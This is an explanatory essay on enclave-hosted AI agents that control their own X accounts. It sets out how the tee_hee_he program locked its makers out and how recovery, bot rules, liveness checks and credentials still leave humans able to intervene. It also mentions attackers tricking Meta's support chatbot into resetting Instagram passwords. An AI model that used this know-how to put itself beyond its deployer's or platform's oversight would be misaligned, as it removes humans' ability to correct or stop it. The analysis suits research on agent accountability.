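The way the account was used is mixed evidence of who owns it. The makers created the account, and it publicised their technology, which favours them. But Russin also asked whether followers would believe they were still following the same account after a change of owner. People followed tee_hee_he because no human was supposed to be writing it, and many would say that it had ended once a human took over. That would be evidence of ownership for a human influencer, but the agent can't benefit from it, and Russin's definition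 of a persona, an individual's interest in the exclusive use of his own identity, doesn't obviously cover a program.

Most likely, the developer or one of the firms owns the account rights and the agent owns nothing. Whoever won a dispute over those rights would still be unable to log in. A court could order the developer to hand over the password, as one ordered the Owocs to do, but the developer would not have it. The winner would have to wait for the release on day seven or ask X for help.

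### X and the Infowars accounts

In November 2024, X intervened in a legal dispute over account ownership, which CNN reported was believed to be the first time a platform had done so. Courts had ordered Alex Jones, who runs the conspiracy site Infowars, to pay more than $1 billion for falsely calling the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. To raise money for the victims' families, a bankruptcy trustee auctioned Infowars, including its social media accounts, and named The Onion, a satirical publication, as the winner. On 25 November, X told the court that it objected only to the transfer of any X accounts, not to the sale as a whole.

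X claimed "superior ownership" of the accounts and called them its "exclusive property", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Claims ‘Superior Ownership’ Over Alex Jones, Infowars X Accounts*. Its lawyers pointed out that earlier courts had only compared the claims of individuals and their employers, and had never asked whether the platform had a better claim than either, according to 404 Media's *X's Objection to the Onion Buying InfoWars Is a Reminder*. They also argued that the *Vital* test supported X's claim because it rests on the reality that companies like X are "the only parties that have truly exclusive control over users' accounts".

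This argument infers ownership from control, as the argument for tee_hee_he does, but with X in the agent's place. Anyone who accepts that inference should conclude that X owns the account, since X has more control over it. But the inference is no more reliable for X. A warehouse company can lock everyone out of its building without owning the goods stored there. X can reply that an account, unlike stored goods, is only a record on its own server. That may be right, but it is a claim about what an account is, and exclusive control doesn't settle it.

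X's contract argument was stronger, and it did not depend on X owning the accounts. X said that Jones and Infowars had only a licence and that X's terms did not let them assign it, so the trustee couldn't transfer it without X's consent.

The trustee answered that he was selling only the bankrupt estate's "rights and interests" in the accounts, whatever these turned out to be. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk Flexes Muscle to Stop Infowars’ X Account Sale to The Onion* (2024), the law professor Alexander Gouzoules said that restrictions on transferring property don't necessarily disappear when it enters bankruptcy. Greg Pesce, a restructuring lawyer, thought the dispute depended on X's terms of use and noted that such terms give platforms broad discretion.

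Other lawyers were more surprised by X's conduct than by its legal position. Goldman told Bloomberg Government that the claim to own every username was not new, but that platforms usually enforce it quietly because they want users to invest in their accounts. He called X's recent reassignment of the username @America an "extremely unusual" use of its power. Toby Butterfield, who teaches social media law at Columbia, told CNN of having never seen a platform argue in court that nobody could transfer an account because the platform would switch it off. Even a buyer who won in court would therefore have needed X's cooperation.

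The court never decided whether X was right. On 9 December 2024 the trustee and X announced a compromise under which the buyer would get the content of Infowars' X accounts but not the accounts themselves. The next day Judge Christopher Lopez rejected the sale because the auction was flawed and the price was low (Smith, *Bankruptcy judge rejects The Onion's bid for Infowars*, 2024). His decision reopened the question of what would happen to the accounts.

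The dispute over the rest of Infowars then moved to the Texas state courts. Law360's *Texas Justices Reject Sandy Hook Families' Infowars Appeal* reports that the state's supreme court left in place orders that stopped a receiver from taking over the site and leasing the company's intellectual property to The Onion. In July 2026, The Onion launched its parody of Infowars on its own website while still seeking control of the original in court (Collins, 2026, *The Onion's new parody of Alex Jones' Infowars starts with $100,000*).

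The compromise shows how a similar dispute over an agent's account might end. An enclave agent can keep a copy of everything it has posted, and its deployers could program it to publish the copy elsewhere if X closed its account. But the agent would have to find its followers again, because they follow an account on X's server. X would still decide whether anyone could use that account.

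## How account recovery can return an account to a human

A company that decides who may use an account can put a human back in charge of an agent's account without a lawsuit and without touching the enclave. The usual way is recovery, which is any procedure by which a platform gives access to someone who lacks the current credentials. *How do I recover my mail.com password?*, from the email provider mail.com, explains that the company invalidates the old password and lets the user choose a new one, rather than giving the old one back. An agent can therefore lose its account even if the enclave never reveals the password.

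Saxe argues in *Account Recovery (v3)* that every service with logins needs a recovery procedure because its human users forget passwords, break phones and sell laptops. An agent's program doesn't forget passwords, but its accounts come with the recovery procedures that the company built for everyone else.

### Codes, waiting periods and decisions about ownership

In a self-service reset, the company's software sends a code to an email address or phone number already on the account, and whoever enters the code can choose a new password. X sends its codes by email or text, and they work for 60 minutes, according to its *How to reset a lost or forgotten password*. Some services also issue backup codes, which users store in case they lose their phone. Nobody at the company reviews a self-service reset, so anyone who has access to the mailbox, the phone or a backup code can get into the account.

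In a delayed reversal, a company keeps using an account's old contact details for a while after someone changes them, because a thief who breaks in may replace the owner's phone number and address. Google may continue to send codes to the old details for seven days after a change, and a new recovery phone number can take up to seven days to start working (Google's *Set up recovery options*). Microsoft's period is 30 days. A sign-in method the user has removed still works until the period ends (Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*). If the user replaces all the contact details at once, Microsoft restricts the account for 30 days, during which the user can't change the password and the old contacts receive warnings (Microsoft's *What does "Security info change is still pending" mean?*).

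These delays would have undermined a handover like tee_hee_he's. Its program requested the attestation immediately after changing the passwords and was due to release the passwords seven days after launch. If the agent had used a Gmail mailbox with a developer's phone number, that phone might have received codes for the whole week. A program that uses Gmail should wait at least eight days after its last change, check that nobody has reversed it, and only then request an attestation. With a Microsoft mailbox, it should change the password before the contact details, then wait a month.

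Sometimes a person can't receive a code at all, and the company's staff or software must decide whose account it is. X asks such people for the username, the associated email address and the date they last had access (*Help with my compromised account*). Google can delay an unusual request by 6 hours to 30 days while it warns the existing contacts, and it cancels the request if it sees the real owner log in during that time. If it decides that the applicant is the owner, it emails them a link for setting a new password (*Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*). The delay may be longer for accounts with two-step login, according to Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed*. Microsoft is stricter and forbids its support agents to send reset links or change account details.

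Google's delay would give an agent that reads its mail and logs in every day time to deny a false claim, but a deployer who can unplug the machine could wait out the delay of up to 30 days without the agent objecting. Google also lets users record a selfie video for use in recovery, presumably as a liveness check. A deployer who had recorded one before the handover could pass that check, while the program could not.

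### Counting the deployer's ways in

An account access graph shows what gives access to each account. *I'm Surprised So Much Is Connected* (Hammann, Crabb and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*, *C*), where *V* is the set of accounts, devices and credentials, *E* is the set of links between them, and *C* is the set of link colours. To access a node, a person needs every node that links to it in the same colour. If links of several colours lead to the node, the full set for any one colour is enough.

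Their example is a phone that someone can unlock with a fingerprint or a PIN. Links of one colour run from the locked phone and the fingerprint to the unlocked phone, and links of another colour run from the locked phone and the PIN to the unlocked phone. The locked phone also displays incoming text messages. Since the owner's email provider sends reset codes by text, a thief who can't unlock the phone can still take over the mailbox. Hammann and colleagues call this a backdoor, meaning that a given attacker can get into the account by using a recovery method but not by the normal login alone.

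Now consider an X account before its deployer hands it to an enclave. The deployer knows the X password and the password of the linked mailbox, and has a phone whose number is on both accounts. They are also logged in to X on a laptop, and they once connected a scheduling app that can post for them. Neither account uses two-factor login, which would add an "all of" link by requiring a second code along with the password. With ∨ standing for "or", the graph amounts to three statements:

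- full control of X = X password ∨ mailbox ∨ phone
- mailbox = mailbox password ∨ phone
- posting on X = full control of X ∨ open session ∨ app's access token

Substituting the first two into the third gives

posting on X = X password ∨ mailbox password ∨ phone ∨ open session ∨ app's access token.

Any one of these five things is enough. They provide six routes because the phone can either receive a code from X directly or open the mailbox, which then receives one.

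Büttner and Gruschka (2024), in *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings*, used such graphs to study the Google and Apple accounts of 185 people. Their accessibility score is roughly the number of things a user would have to lose before being locked out. The deployer's score for posting on X is five. An ordinary user would want a high score, but an enclave agent needs its deployer's score to be zero. Overlooking a single item leaves the deployer with a way in, and it is easy to overlook one even in good faith. Hammann and colleagues interviewed 20 people and found them largely unaware of how their own accounts depended on one another.

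The graph leaves out decisions by companies. Büttner and Gruschka excluded customer service from their Apple model because they couldn't easily represent it. In the X example, at least three more routes depend on someone else's decision:

- The mailbox provider can set a new mailbox password, which makes it possible to receive a reset code from X.
- X can put the deployer's old phone number back on the account.
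- X can accept the deployer's report that someone has stolen the account.

The deployer therefore has nine routes before the handover, six of which need nobody's permission.

### How tee_hee_he locked its makers out

Nous Research published the steps that the tee_hee_he program took. The makers first typed in the mailbox login. Using a web browser inside the enclave, the program checked that the mailbox had no recovery options and then changed its password. Next it logged in to X, set a new password, replaced the linked email address with that of the secured mailbox, and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions. It created an access token for its own use only after completing these steps.

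The program had to deal with the mailbox before X. Otherwise, a developer who still had the mailbox password could have requested a reset code and undone the change on X. It also had to disconnect the old apps before creating its own token, or it would have cut off its own access too.

Applied to the example account, the steps close all six routes:

| What the deployer had | How it led to the X account | What the program did |
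|---|---|---|
| X password | Log in | Set a new X password |
| Mailbox password | Get a reset code by email | Set a new mailbox password |
| Phone | Get a reset code by text | Deleted the phone number from X |
| Phone | Reset the mailbox, then get a code by email | Accepted only a mailbox without recovery options |
| Open session | Post from the laptop | Ended all sessions |
| App's access token | Post through the app | Disconnected all apps |

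A Cock.li mailbox also avoids the waiting periods at Google and Microsoft, because it has no old contact details that anyone could revert to.

Other mailboxes might need further checks. For example, someone who had set a mailbox to forward all incoming messages would still receive X's reset codes after the password changed. In its description, Nous Research mentions neither forwarding rules nor sessions left open in the mailbox. These may not have been a problem at Cock.li, and anyone reviewing the published code could see whether the program checked for them.

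### What Cock.li and X could still do

None of these steps affects the three routes that depend on a company's decision. Cock.li's operator could still let someone into the mailbox. On mailcow, a widely used mail server program, the administrator can set the backup address that receives a user's reset message. Cock.li may use different software, but whoever runs a mail server can generally edit its list of users. By Hammann and colleagues' definition, the X account had a backdoor with respect to any developer who could persuade Cock.li to help. Before the handover, the same developer did not need a backdoor because the normal login worked.

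An encrypted mailbox would not fix this, because X sends reset codes as ordinary email, which the mailbox provider can normally read when it arrives, even if it then encrypts the message for storage. *SoK*, a 2025 survey of login and recovery methods by Blessing, Hugenroth and colleagues, points out that a provider of end-to-end encryption cannot restore a user's data if the user loses the key, but the reset codes are not end-to-end encrypted when they arrive.

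Deleting the deployer's phone number from an X account may not permanently prevent recovery by text message. According to X's *Help with email address access*, a person who has lost access can submit a phone number to support. If that number was previously associated with the account, X will review the request and may put the number back, which would make recovery by text message possible again. X evidently keeps a record of former numbers, and it gives no time limit for using them. A deployer who wanted to rule this out would have to start with an account that had never had their number.

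The deployer could also report the account as stolen. The report would look convincing because a browser running in a data centre had, in a short time, changed the password and email address, deleted the phone number, and ended every session, much as a thief would. X lists sharing login details with a malicious outside application as one way accounts become compromised, and it might find an enclave program hard to distinguish from such an application. X asks for the username, which is public, and for the original email address and date of last access, which the deployer could truthfully supply.

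X might ignore the old address and reply to the current one, where the agent would receive the message. But a company that always did this could never help a victim whose address a thief had replaced. In *Lost and Found*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Rao (2025) calls account recovery "insecure by design", partly because the company can't verify that a recovery request is authentic and has trouble telling honest users from attackers.

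An honest deployer may also try to recover the account. If the agent starts posting threats, the deployer has a good reason to want the account back, because X's terms make the deployer responsible for what it does. X also has a good reason to agree. For followers, the result is the same as if the deployer had lied, because a person can now post as the agent.

### Why the attestation stays the same

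Phala wrote that attestation let anyone confirm that tee_hee_he was running according to its public code "without interference from any third party", including its creators. This is roughly true of the program, but attestation could not rule out interference with the account.

Suppose the program produces a valid quote on Monday, and on Wednesday X accepts a theft report and gives the deployer a new password. A follower who obtains another quote on Thursday will see the same measurements and the same username, which nothing has prompted the program to change. The quote is still accurate because it covers only the enclave, and X made its decision outside it.

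The makers could improve on this by having the program log in to X every hour and attest to the result, so that followers would learn of a new password within an hour. This would detect a recovery after it happened, but a successful login would not show whether X would grant the next recovery request. The check would also miss X's staff letting someone use the account without changing the password.

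A better remedy is for the agent to sign each post with its key. Nous Research suggested that followers could then treat only signed posts as the AI's, and Phala mentioned that the attestation included a key for signing messages. A deployer who recovered the account could publish under the agent's name but couldn't sign the posts, so a careful reader could distinguish them from the agent's. The deployer could still delete old posts, read private messages, or deceive the many followers who would never check a signature.

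### A mail server inside the enclave

Nous Research also mentioned securing the mailbox by running an email server inside the enclave, which would remove Cock.li from the graph. But an email address also needs a domain name, such as agent.example, and the agent would have to rent one through a company called a registrar.

When X sends a reset code to the agent's address, X's mail system checks the public records for agent.example to find which machine receives the domain's mail. The customer can change these records through an account with the registrar. If someone gets into that account and enters the address of a different machine, X will deliver the code there instead of to the enclave's mail server, even though that server is still running and its passwords are intact.

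Companies that serve ordinary customers accept control of a domain as a legitimate way to recover an account. The cloud company DigitalOcean advises customers who have lost access to their login email to renew their domain's registration or set up another email server (*I lost access to the email I use to log in*). At the email provider Purelymail, an account's administrator can enable recovery through a domain and then regain the account by adding a line of text to the domain's public DNS records (*Password Reset*). Some registrars also host email. At Joker.com, a customer who has lost a mailbox password can set a new one through the registrar's site (*Mailboxes*).

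The connection is not always obvious to customers. After a series of domain thefts in 2024, Krebs on Security (2024) quoted a help guide for people whose domains had moved from Google Domains to Squarespace, a website company. The guide said that if they had bought Google's business email service with the domain, anyone with access to their Squarespace account also had a backdoor into their email unless they had disabled that access. It warned that most teams did not know these Squarespace accounts existed.

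Registrars also make recovery decisions, and sometimes get them wrong. eth.limo (2026), a service that lets ordinary browsers open websites with Ethereum names, described how an attacker impersonated a team member to its registrar, easyDNS, and gained access to its account at 19:07 on 17 April. The attacker redirected the domain at 02:23 the next morning, and easyDNS returned the account to eth.limo at 07:49. The attacker controlled the domain's records for more than five hours, which is long enough to use a reset code from X, since a code arrives in seconds and works for an hour. An enclave agent's deployer could probably persuade a registrar more easily than this attacker did, because the deployer most likely registered and paid for the domain.

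The agent can make such a takeover harder. Parameter reports that DNSSEC, a system of signatures on domain records, prevented harm in the eth.limo case because the attacker's records failed the check. An enclave could keep the signing key for its own domain. But the registrar passes the key's fingerprint to the organisation that runs the top-level domain, so someone who controlled the registrar account could eventually replace or remove the fingerprint. DNSSEC also protects only mail from senders that check the signatures.

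Parameter also reports that eth.limo was moving to a registrar service that doesn't offer account recovery. An agent could do the same, but it would lose the domain for good if its enclave failed. Apple offers individual users a similar choice. Büttner and Gruschka write that once a user sets up a printable recovery key, that key is the only way to recover the account. An enclave that generated and kept such a key would block recovery through customer service as long as Apple followed its own rule, though Apple would still have the technical power to change it. An agent with a domain must also pay to renew it. If the agent misses a payment and the registration lapses, the next person to register the name can receive mail sent to it.

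### How often companies give accounts back

In practice, a company may be unlikely to reverse a clean handover that the deployer had announced in public. Even people who lose their accounts through no fault of their own often complain that nobody will help.

X's stated policy supports this objection. X tells users who have neither the linked mailbox nor a verified phone number that it is "unable to continue troubleshooting" and that they can open a new account. One user, in *My X Account @SolarEnergyMaps Was Hacked and Locked by an Authenticator App* (2025), reported waiting ten days without help after a hijacker added two-factor login to the account. Jack Owoc's need for a subpoena to TikTok in the *Vital* case also supports the objection.

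But written policies are an unreliable guide to what companies do. Büttner and Gruschka cite a study by Amft and colleagues that examined the recovery documentation of 1,303 websites and tested the actual procedure on 71 of them. The researchers found significant differences between the documented and actual procedures, and found insecure procedures that let them bypass two-factor login.

Twitter returned one account to its owner twice within three weeks. In *I lost my twitter account* (2020), the programmer Daniel Stenberg, writing as bagder, reported that someone took over his account at 00:50 on 16 November 2020 and removed his email address from it. He had the account back about 44 hours later. *Twitter lockout, again* (2020) describes how he was locked out on 3 December, with a stranger's address on the account, and how Twitter restored it that night. Both times he received a standard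 password-reset email with no explanation. He had been in contact with Twitter's security staff and had a verified account with almost 24,000 followers, so an ordinary user might have waited longer. Both recoveries also took place two years before Elon Musk bought the company.

Stenberg was the rightful holder both times, so his case shows that staff could override the current email address, but not that they would do so for someone who had given the account away. Companies sometimes hand accounts to people with no claim to them. In June 2026 Meta disclosed that attackers had used its AI support chatbot to steal more than 20,000 Instagram accounts (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*). *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the attackers had been tricking the chatbot into resetting passwords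 for months before Meta fixed the flaw.

This evidence doesn't show how often recovery requests succeed. The user stories come only from people who chose to publish them, whether angry or successful, and the Instagram figure includes thefts but not the requests that the chatbot refused. No known case involves a deployer asking for an enclave agent's account back. X would probably refuse most such requests, especially if its staff knew about the handover.

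A deployer can ask more than once, so a low chance per request can still add up. If each request independently has a 2% chance of success, a deployer who asks every month for a year has a chance of 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%, of succeeding at least once. The true figures could be much lower if staff can see that a colleague has already refused, or higher if the deployer knows someone at the company. So the objection is fairly persuasive for a one-week experiment like tee_hee_he, but less so for an agent meant to keep its account for years.

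Two-factor login would be a simple precaution. The flaw in Meta's chatbot affected only Instagram accounts without it, and an enclave could generate and keep the secret that produces the second code. Nous Research's steps don't include this. Two-factor login wouldn't stop the platform's own staff, though. Stenberg lost his account a second time even though he had turned it on with an authenticator app.

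## Rules for bots and tests for humans

Even a deployer who never asks for an account back may have to help run it. X has separate rules for bots and people, so an enclave agent has to either declare itself a bot or pass as an ordinary user. X requires a declared bot to name a human manager, and it may ask an agent passing as an ordinary user to show a live human face.

### Declaring the agent a bot

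X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, let bots post for "entertainment, informational, or novelty purposes" without asking first, and tee_hee_he's half-hourly posts would probably have qualified. X's developer guidelines also require every automated account that uses its API to turn on an "Automated" label, state in its bio that it is a bot and who operates it, and link to an account that a human manages.

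The label seems to suit an enclave agent only in part. X's *About automated account labels* tells readers that a labelled account "is not human-run", which is what tee_hee_he's makers wanted people to believe. But it also describes such accounts as "created and managed by other people on X", and turning on the label shows everyone the manager's own account. Someone who clicked through from tee_hee_he's profile to a developer's would reasonably assume that the developer could post from both.

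Whether this contradicts the agent's claim depends on what "manage" means. If it means being able to log in, an agent whose deployer has given up the password can't truthfully name a manager. If it means being the person X contacts and holds responsible, the deployer qualifies, because X's terms make them responsible anyway. The developer guidelines give "accountability and contact purposes" as the reason for the link, which favours the second reading. An honest bio might then read "Bot deployed by Example Labs, who cannot log in". X doesn't describe the linked account as able to post as the bot or reset its password.

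The link does give the deployer some influence, though. If they delete their own account, or X suspends it, the agent no longer has a human-run account to link to and is in breach of the rules through no fault of its own. It would need another person's agreement to fix this. The link would also help a deployer trying to recover the agent's account, since X's records would list them as its manager.

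Some of X's other conditions assume that a person can access the bot's data. X may audit a developer once a year, and the developer must provide access and documentation. Developers must also delete a post from their systems within 24 hours if X asks. The makers of tee_hee_he couldn't have deleted a post by hand because the agent's memory database was in the enclave. They could have written the program to delete posts at X's request and to publish records for an audit, but they would have had to do so before the handover.

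The rule on consent is harder to satisfy. A program that acts through another user's account needs that user's express consent and must stop immediately if they opt out. If the deployer is still the user, as they probably are under X's terms, they have the right to stop the agent's posts, and a program built to ignore its deployer would violate that right. The makers might reply that the agent acts through its own account, but they would need to show that it can own one. A service that lends accounts through an enclave would have the same problem. The Liquefaction wallet can grant access that nobody can revoke for a week, but X requires that the lender be able to revoke it immediately.

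### Replying to people

X's automation rules require "prior written and explicit approval" for any AI reply bot, though an agent that only posts and never replies needs no approval. The developer guidelines bar even approved bots from impersonating a human. A reply bot may reply only to people who have invited contact, once per interaction, and must offer them an easy way to opt out.

X has enforced part of this in software since 23 February 2026, when it began blocking uninvited replies from programs. According to Cubbins, a technology reporter, the block covers the Free, Basic, Pro and pay-per-use plans but exempts Enterprise customers and "Public Utility" apps. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, called the campaign "Operation Kill the bots".

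The approval requirement lets X refuse an agent before it writes its first reply. Somebody must also apply for approval and, presumably, describe what the bot will do. That description is simple for a bot that answers questions about train times but awkward for an agent whose appeal is that nobody decides what it will write. The deployer also can't promise to correct such an agent later.

### Scripting the website

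The sharpest conflict concerns how tee_hee_he took over its account. Under X's automation rules, automating X by any route other than its programming interface, "such as scripting the X website", may lead to permanent suspension. The developer guidelines state the same penalty without the "may". Tee_hee_he posted through the permitted interface, with an access token, but it had first used an automated browser inside the enclave to lock its makers out. Under the 2026 rules, that browser use alone would put the account at risk of permanent suspension before its first post.

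The makers couldn't have avoided this by changing the password by hand, because they would then have known the new one. The program couldn't have used X's official interface either, because it lets programs do things like read, post and send messages but not take over an account's login. So the proof that no person could log in relied on a technique that X forbids. To produce the same proof within the rules, a deployer would need X's cooperation, such as an official way for a program to set a password that nobody has seen.

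The ban also rules out the hourly, attested login that would alert followers to a new password, because those logins would be scripted too. X does allow the agent to check instead that its access token still works, but this would miss any recovery that left the token valid.

X's corporate group is less strict about bots on other companies' websites. SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026) advertises bots that run on their own cloud computers and "can use every app and website the same way you do". X's rules make no exception for a customer who uses such a bot on X. MediaPost's *X Wants Brands To Make Their Own Chatbots* (2026) reports that, around the same time, X opened an interface for companies that want customer-service agents in its X Chat app. X seems to welcome automation when it goes through a channel that X can measure, charge for and switch off.

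### GitHub, LinkedIn and Moltbook

GitHub, where programmers store and share code, bars bots from registering accounts but lets a person set up a "machine account" for automated tasks. That person accepts the terms on the account's behalf, supplies an email address and is responsible for what the machine does. Several people may direct the account, but GitHub doesn't require any of them to do so day to day. An enclave agent fits this arrangement fairly well if its deployer opens the account and accepts that responsibility. The agent would not be allowed to open a second account by itself.

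LinkedIn offers no such option. A member's profile must represent a real person, and the user agreement forbids using bots to post, comment or send messages without authorisation. An agent with its own profile would break the first rule even if it never broke the second, and labelling the profile as a bot would only confirm that.

Moltbook, which launched in January 2026, is a social network where AI agents post and humans are only supposed to watch. At launch, an agent still needed a human with an X account to join, because each agent received a claim link to pass to its human owner, who confirmed ownership by posting on X. Moltbook also had the opposite problem from X's, because it had no reliable way to tell whether an "agent" was really a human with a script. An enclave's attestation would help here, since it shows which program is running and can show that the program takes no instructions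 from a person.

GitHub and Moltbook both accept machines as users in some sense, but want a person to answer for each one. Their rules conflict with a claim that nobody is responsible for the agent, but not with the narrower claim that only the agent can log in.

### X's liveness checks

An agent that doesn't declare itself avoids the label and the approval process, but it must pass X's tests for people. X's authenticity policy has for some time allowed it to lock a suspicious account until the user supplies a phone number or solves a puzzle. In October 2026 X added liveness checks. *Explaining liveness detection* (Rijo, 2026) defines liveness detection as a set of techniques for deciding whether a captured face, finger or voice belongs to a living person physically present at the sensor rather than, for instance, to a photograph.

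X may require a check that the user is human when its systems flag an account for "unusual or automated-looking activity", in the company's words (MediaPost, *X Asks Flagged Accounts To Prove Their Humanness*, 2026). According to Hutchinson's *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (2026), the user then submits a selfie video or uses Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint readers. X also planned a version in which the user waves a hand at the camera.

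A user who doesn't complete a check that they are human can be locked out of their account. The Japanese blogger Spiegel (2026) describes this in *𝕏 に人間と認められなかったので活動を停止します* ("X didn't recognise me as human, so I'm stopping"). A browser setting had ended Spiegel's login session. When Spiegel tried to sign in again, X asked for confirmation that the user was human and said to continue in its phone app. Switching browsers didn't help. Spiegel had never installed the app on a phone, so tried it on a tablet, where X required a biometric check. Spiegel refused and gave up on X, but couldn't delete the account without signing in.

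This is one person's report, and other users may have had other ways to pass the check. But if X's checks generally work like this, they create a problem for an enclave agent beyond the need for a face. Spiegel met the biometric check while signing in through the app. A person who wanted to pass it for the agent would apparently have to sign in to the agent's account on their own device, so the program would have to give them the password, which would end the agent's exclusive access. The program could change the password again afterwards and close the person's session, but that would require another scripted browser session, which might well trigger another check.

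The handover itself is likely to trigger a check because it looks much like account theft. An agent that already had an access token might be able to keep posting if X blocked only new logins. If X locked the whole account, the agent could not post until a person passed the check, though its old posts might stay up.

X has a good reason to ask flagged accounts for a selfie instead of suspending them all. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 accounts are bots, and X's system flags 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 2% of the people. It would flag 90 bots and 18 people, so one flagged account in six would belong to a person. These figures are invented, but *X Is Fighting an AI Bot Problem* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that genuine users are increasingly caught in X's crackdown. A selfie lets most of those 18 people back in within about a minute. An honest enclave agent can't regain access this way, even if its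 posts are harmless.

### Phone numbers and selfies at Google

Mailboxes come with similar tests. Google asks some users to confirm that they are real people before they can use features that spammers often abuse. Google's *Take steps to gain access to certain features and services* lists several methods: a code sent by text message, a check of the user's phone or tablet, a selfie video, a government identity document, or a request for another Google account to vouch for them. Not every method is available to every user. A user whose selfie video fails twice must wait 30 days to try again.

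Google is more lenient than X was with Spiegel. A user who declines to verify can keep the account without the restricted features, and may get some of them back later anyway. An enclave agent that needed its mailbox mainly for X's reset codes might manage on those terms if it could still receive mail.

The phone number used for the text-message check doesn't have to be one already associated with the account, so a deployer could receive a code once without making their phone a recovery method. Google limits how many accounts a person can create with each number, which makes it expensive to open them in bulk.

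Google uses selfies both to unlock features by confirming that a real person is present and to help locked-out users recover their accounts. Google's *Take, manage & use a selfie video* explains that a locked-out user records a new video while performing an action such as turning their head, and Google compares their face with the face in their earlier video. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reports that Google also checks the sign-in attempt for suspicious activity, so a matching face may not always be enough.

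A program taking over a Google account should delete any sign-in selfie before it requests an attestation. Google removes the deleted video only "after a period of time" and may keep it longer if the user has violated a policy. Google doesn't say whether the video could still match during that period, so a cautious program couldn't give an exact date for the end of the handover. It would be safer to start with an account that has never had a selfie. Accounts in Google's Advanced Protection Program can't add one. Neither can the Google Workspace accounts that companies use, but a company's administrator can usually reset the password on those.

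Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can check a user's face even if the user never recorded it beforehand. According to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*, it may request a video selfie or an identity document when it needs to verify an account's "true" owner. It turns the face into an embedding, a set of numbers describing its features, and compares this with embeddings of photos the user has uploaded, including former Facebook profile pictures. If a deployer hands an old personal account to an agent, the deployer's face might still match after the profile picture is replaced.

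### Age checks

Some checks are required by law. Since December 2025, Australia has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep people under 16 from having accounts, and Britain requires services that show pornography to check that visitors are adults. A platform has less freedom to waive these checks for an agent than to waive its own bot check.

*Xで「Age-restricted account」、生年月日の追加でロックされる事例も* (Funaki, November 2026) reports that X had begun hiding some profiles behind an "Age-restricted account" notice until the viewer added a date of birth. X had not announced the change, but Funaki connected it with British and European rules. If the date showed that the viewer had been under 13 when they opened their account, X locked the account, even if they were now an adult.

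An enclave agent has no date of birth. If it entered the date its program first ran, X would take it for a small child and probably lock its account. The deployer's date of birth is easier to defend, because the deployer is probably the user who has a contract with X. But X's records would then describe the deployer, and only the deployer could supply proof if X asked for it. Hutchinson reports that X is developing an age check that uses Grok, its AI model, and already uses an outside company, Au10tix, to verify the identity of people who want certain features.

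These laws exist to protect children, so a platform could perhaps exempt accounts that declare themselves automated. That would be a real advantage of declaring, since an agent that had presented itself as a person could hardly ask for the exemption.

### Why a face can't move into an enclave

A deployer can hand over a password to the program because the platform will replace it with a new one. But the deployer still has their face after the handover, and neither the program nor the platform can replace it. An enclave could store a video of the deployer's face, but liveness checks are designed to reject recordings.

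A passport is similar. The enclave can keep a scan, but the government issued the document to a named person, who can get a replacement if they lose it. If a platform compares the photo with a live face, the enclave can't use the scan without that person.

What the deployer retains depends on the check they passed:

| Check | What passing shows | What the person keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Code sent to a phone | Someone could read messages sent to that number | The phone number, which may also work for recovery if it is still on the account |
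| Hand wave, or a selfie with no comparison | A living person was at the camera | No special claim to the account, though the agent will need a person again if the platform repeats the check |
| Face ID or Touch ID | Someone enrolled on that device was present | The device, and any session still open on it |
| Selfie compared with an earlier video or photo | The same person was present as before | The face that the platform will look for next time |
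| Identity document | A named person, if the platform also compares faces | The document, and their name in the platform's records |

Face ID also relies on an enclave. An iPhone compares the user's face with stored data in a sealed part of its processor, and the app receives only the result. So X would learn from a successful check that somebody who could unlock the phone was there, but not who it was. The agent's enclave is used for the opposite purpose, to assure the agent's followers that no human is involved.

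An account access graph makes it possible to state the deployer's influence more exactly. A selfie that works for recovery adds an "or", and a liveness check adds an "and":

- mailbox = mailbox password ∨ deployer's face
- signing in to X, when X requires a check = X password ∧ a living person

In the first case, the deployer can get into the account without the agent. In the second, the agent needs a person's help to get in. That person, usually the deployer, can refuse or set conditions, and might agree to pass the check only if the agent stops criticising their company. If the check compares faces, only the deployer can pass it.

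The deployer's power is narrower than X's, because they can't choose when a check happens and may have no influence between checks. If the deployer dies, loses interest or falls out with the project, nobody can pass the check. Requiring a face therefore gives the deployer a veto over the agent, but it also makes the account depend on one person's continued presence, which an enclave agent was supposed to avoid.

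### Personhood credentials

Some researchers want websites to be able to confirm that a user is human without learning who the user is. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues propose that an issuer, such as a government, check that someone is a real person and then give them a digital credential, with each issuer giving at most one per person. The person could use it on many websites, and neither the sites nor the issuer could trace them from one to another.

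In a simple version, the credential contains a secret number *s* that stays on the person's phone. When a website asks for proof of personhood, the phone computes a pseudonym

*n* = *F*(*s*, *website*),

where *F* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards to find *s*. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that *s* belongs to a valid credential. The same person always gets the same pseudonym at a given site, so the site can limit them to, say, one or two accounts. At another site they get a pseudonym that looks unrelated.

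An AI agent couldn't obtain such a credential itself because the issuer would give credentials only to people, but a person could give theirs to an agent. The credential is only data, so unlike a face, it could be stored in an enclave where nobody could read it. It would then show only that some person had once visited an issuer, and a website that took it as evidence of a human user would be wrong.

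Adler and colleagues recognise that people might sell or lend their credentials, and discuss remedies such as making credentials expire and requiring holders to prove their identity again. The deployer would have to take part in each renewal. An issuer also has to help people who lose their phones, presumably by cancelling the old credential and issuing a new one. A deployer could therefore disable the agent's credential by reporting a loss, without touching the enclave. Account recovery at X has the same weakness, but here it lies with the issuer. A widely used issuer could affect the agent's accounts at many websites at once.

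It would be more honest for a person to use their credential to vouch for an agent that openly declares itself a program. Adler and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement, in which an agent could show that it acts for a real person without revealing who. The website could reduce spam by limiting each person to a few agents, and the deployer wouldn't have to link a named account.

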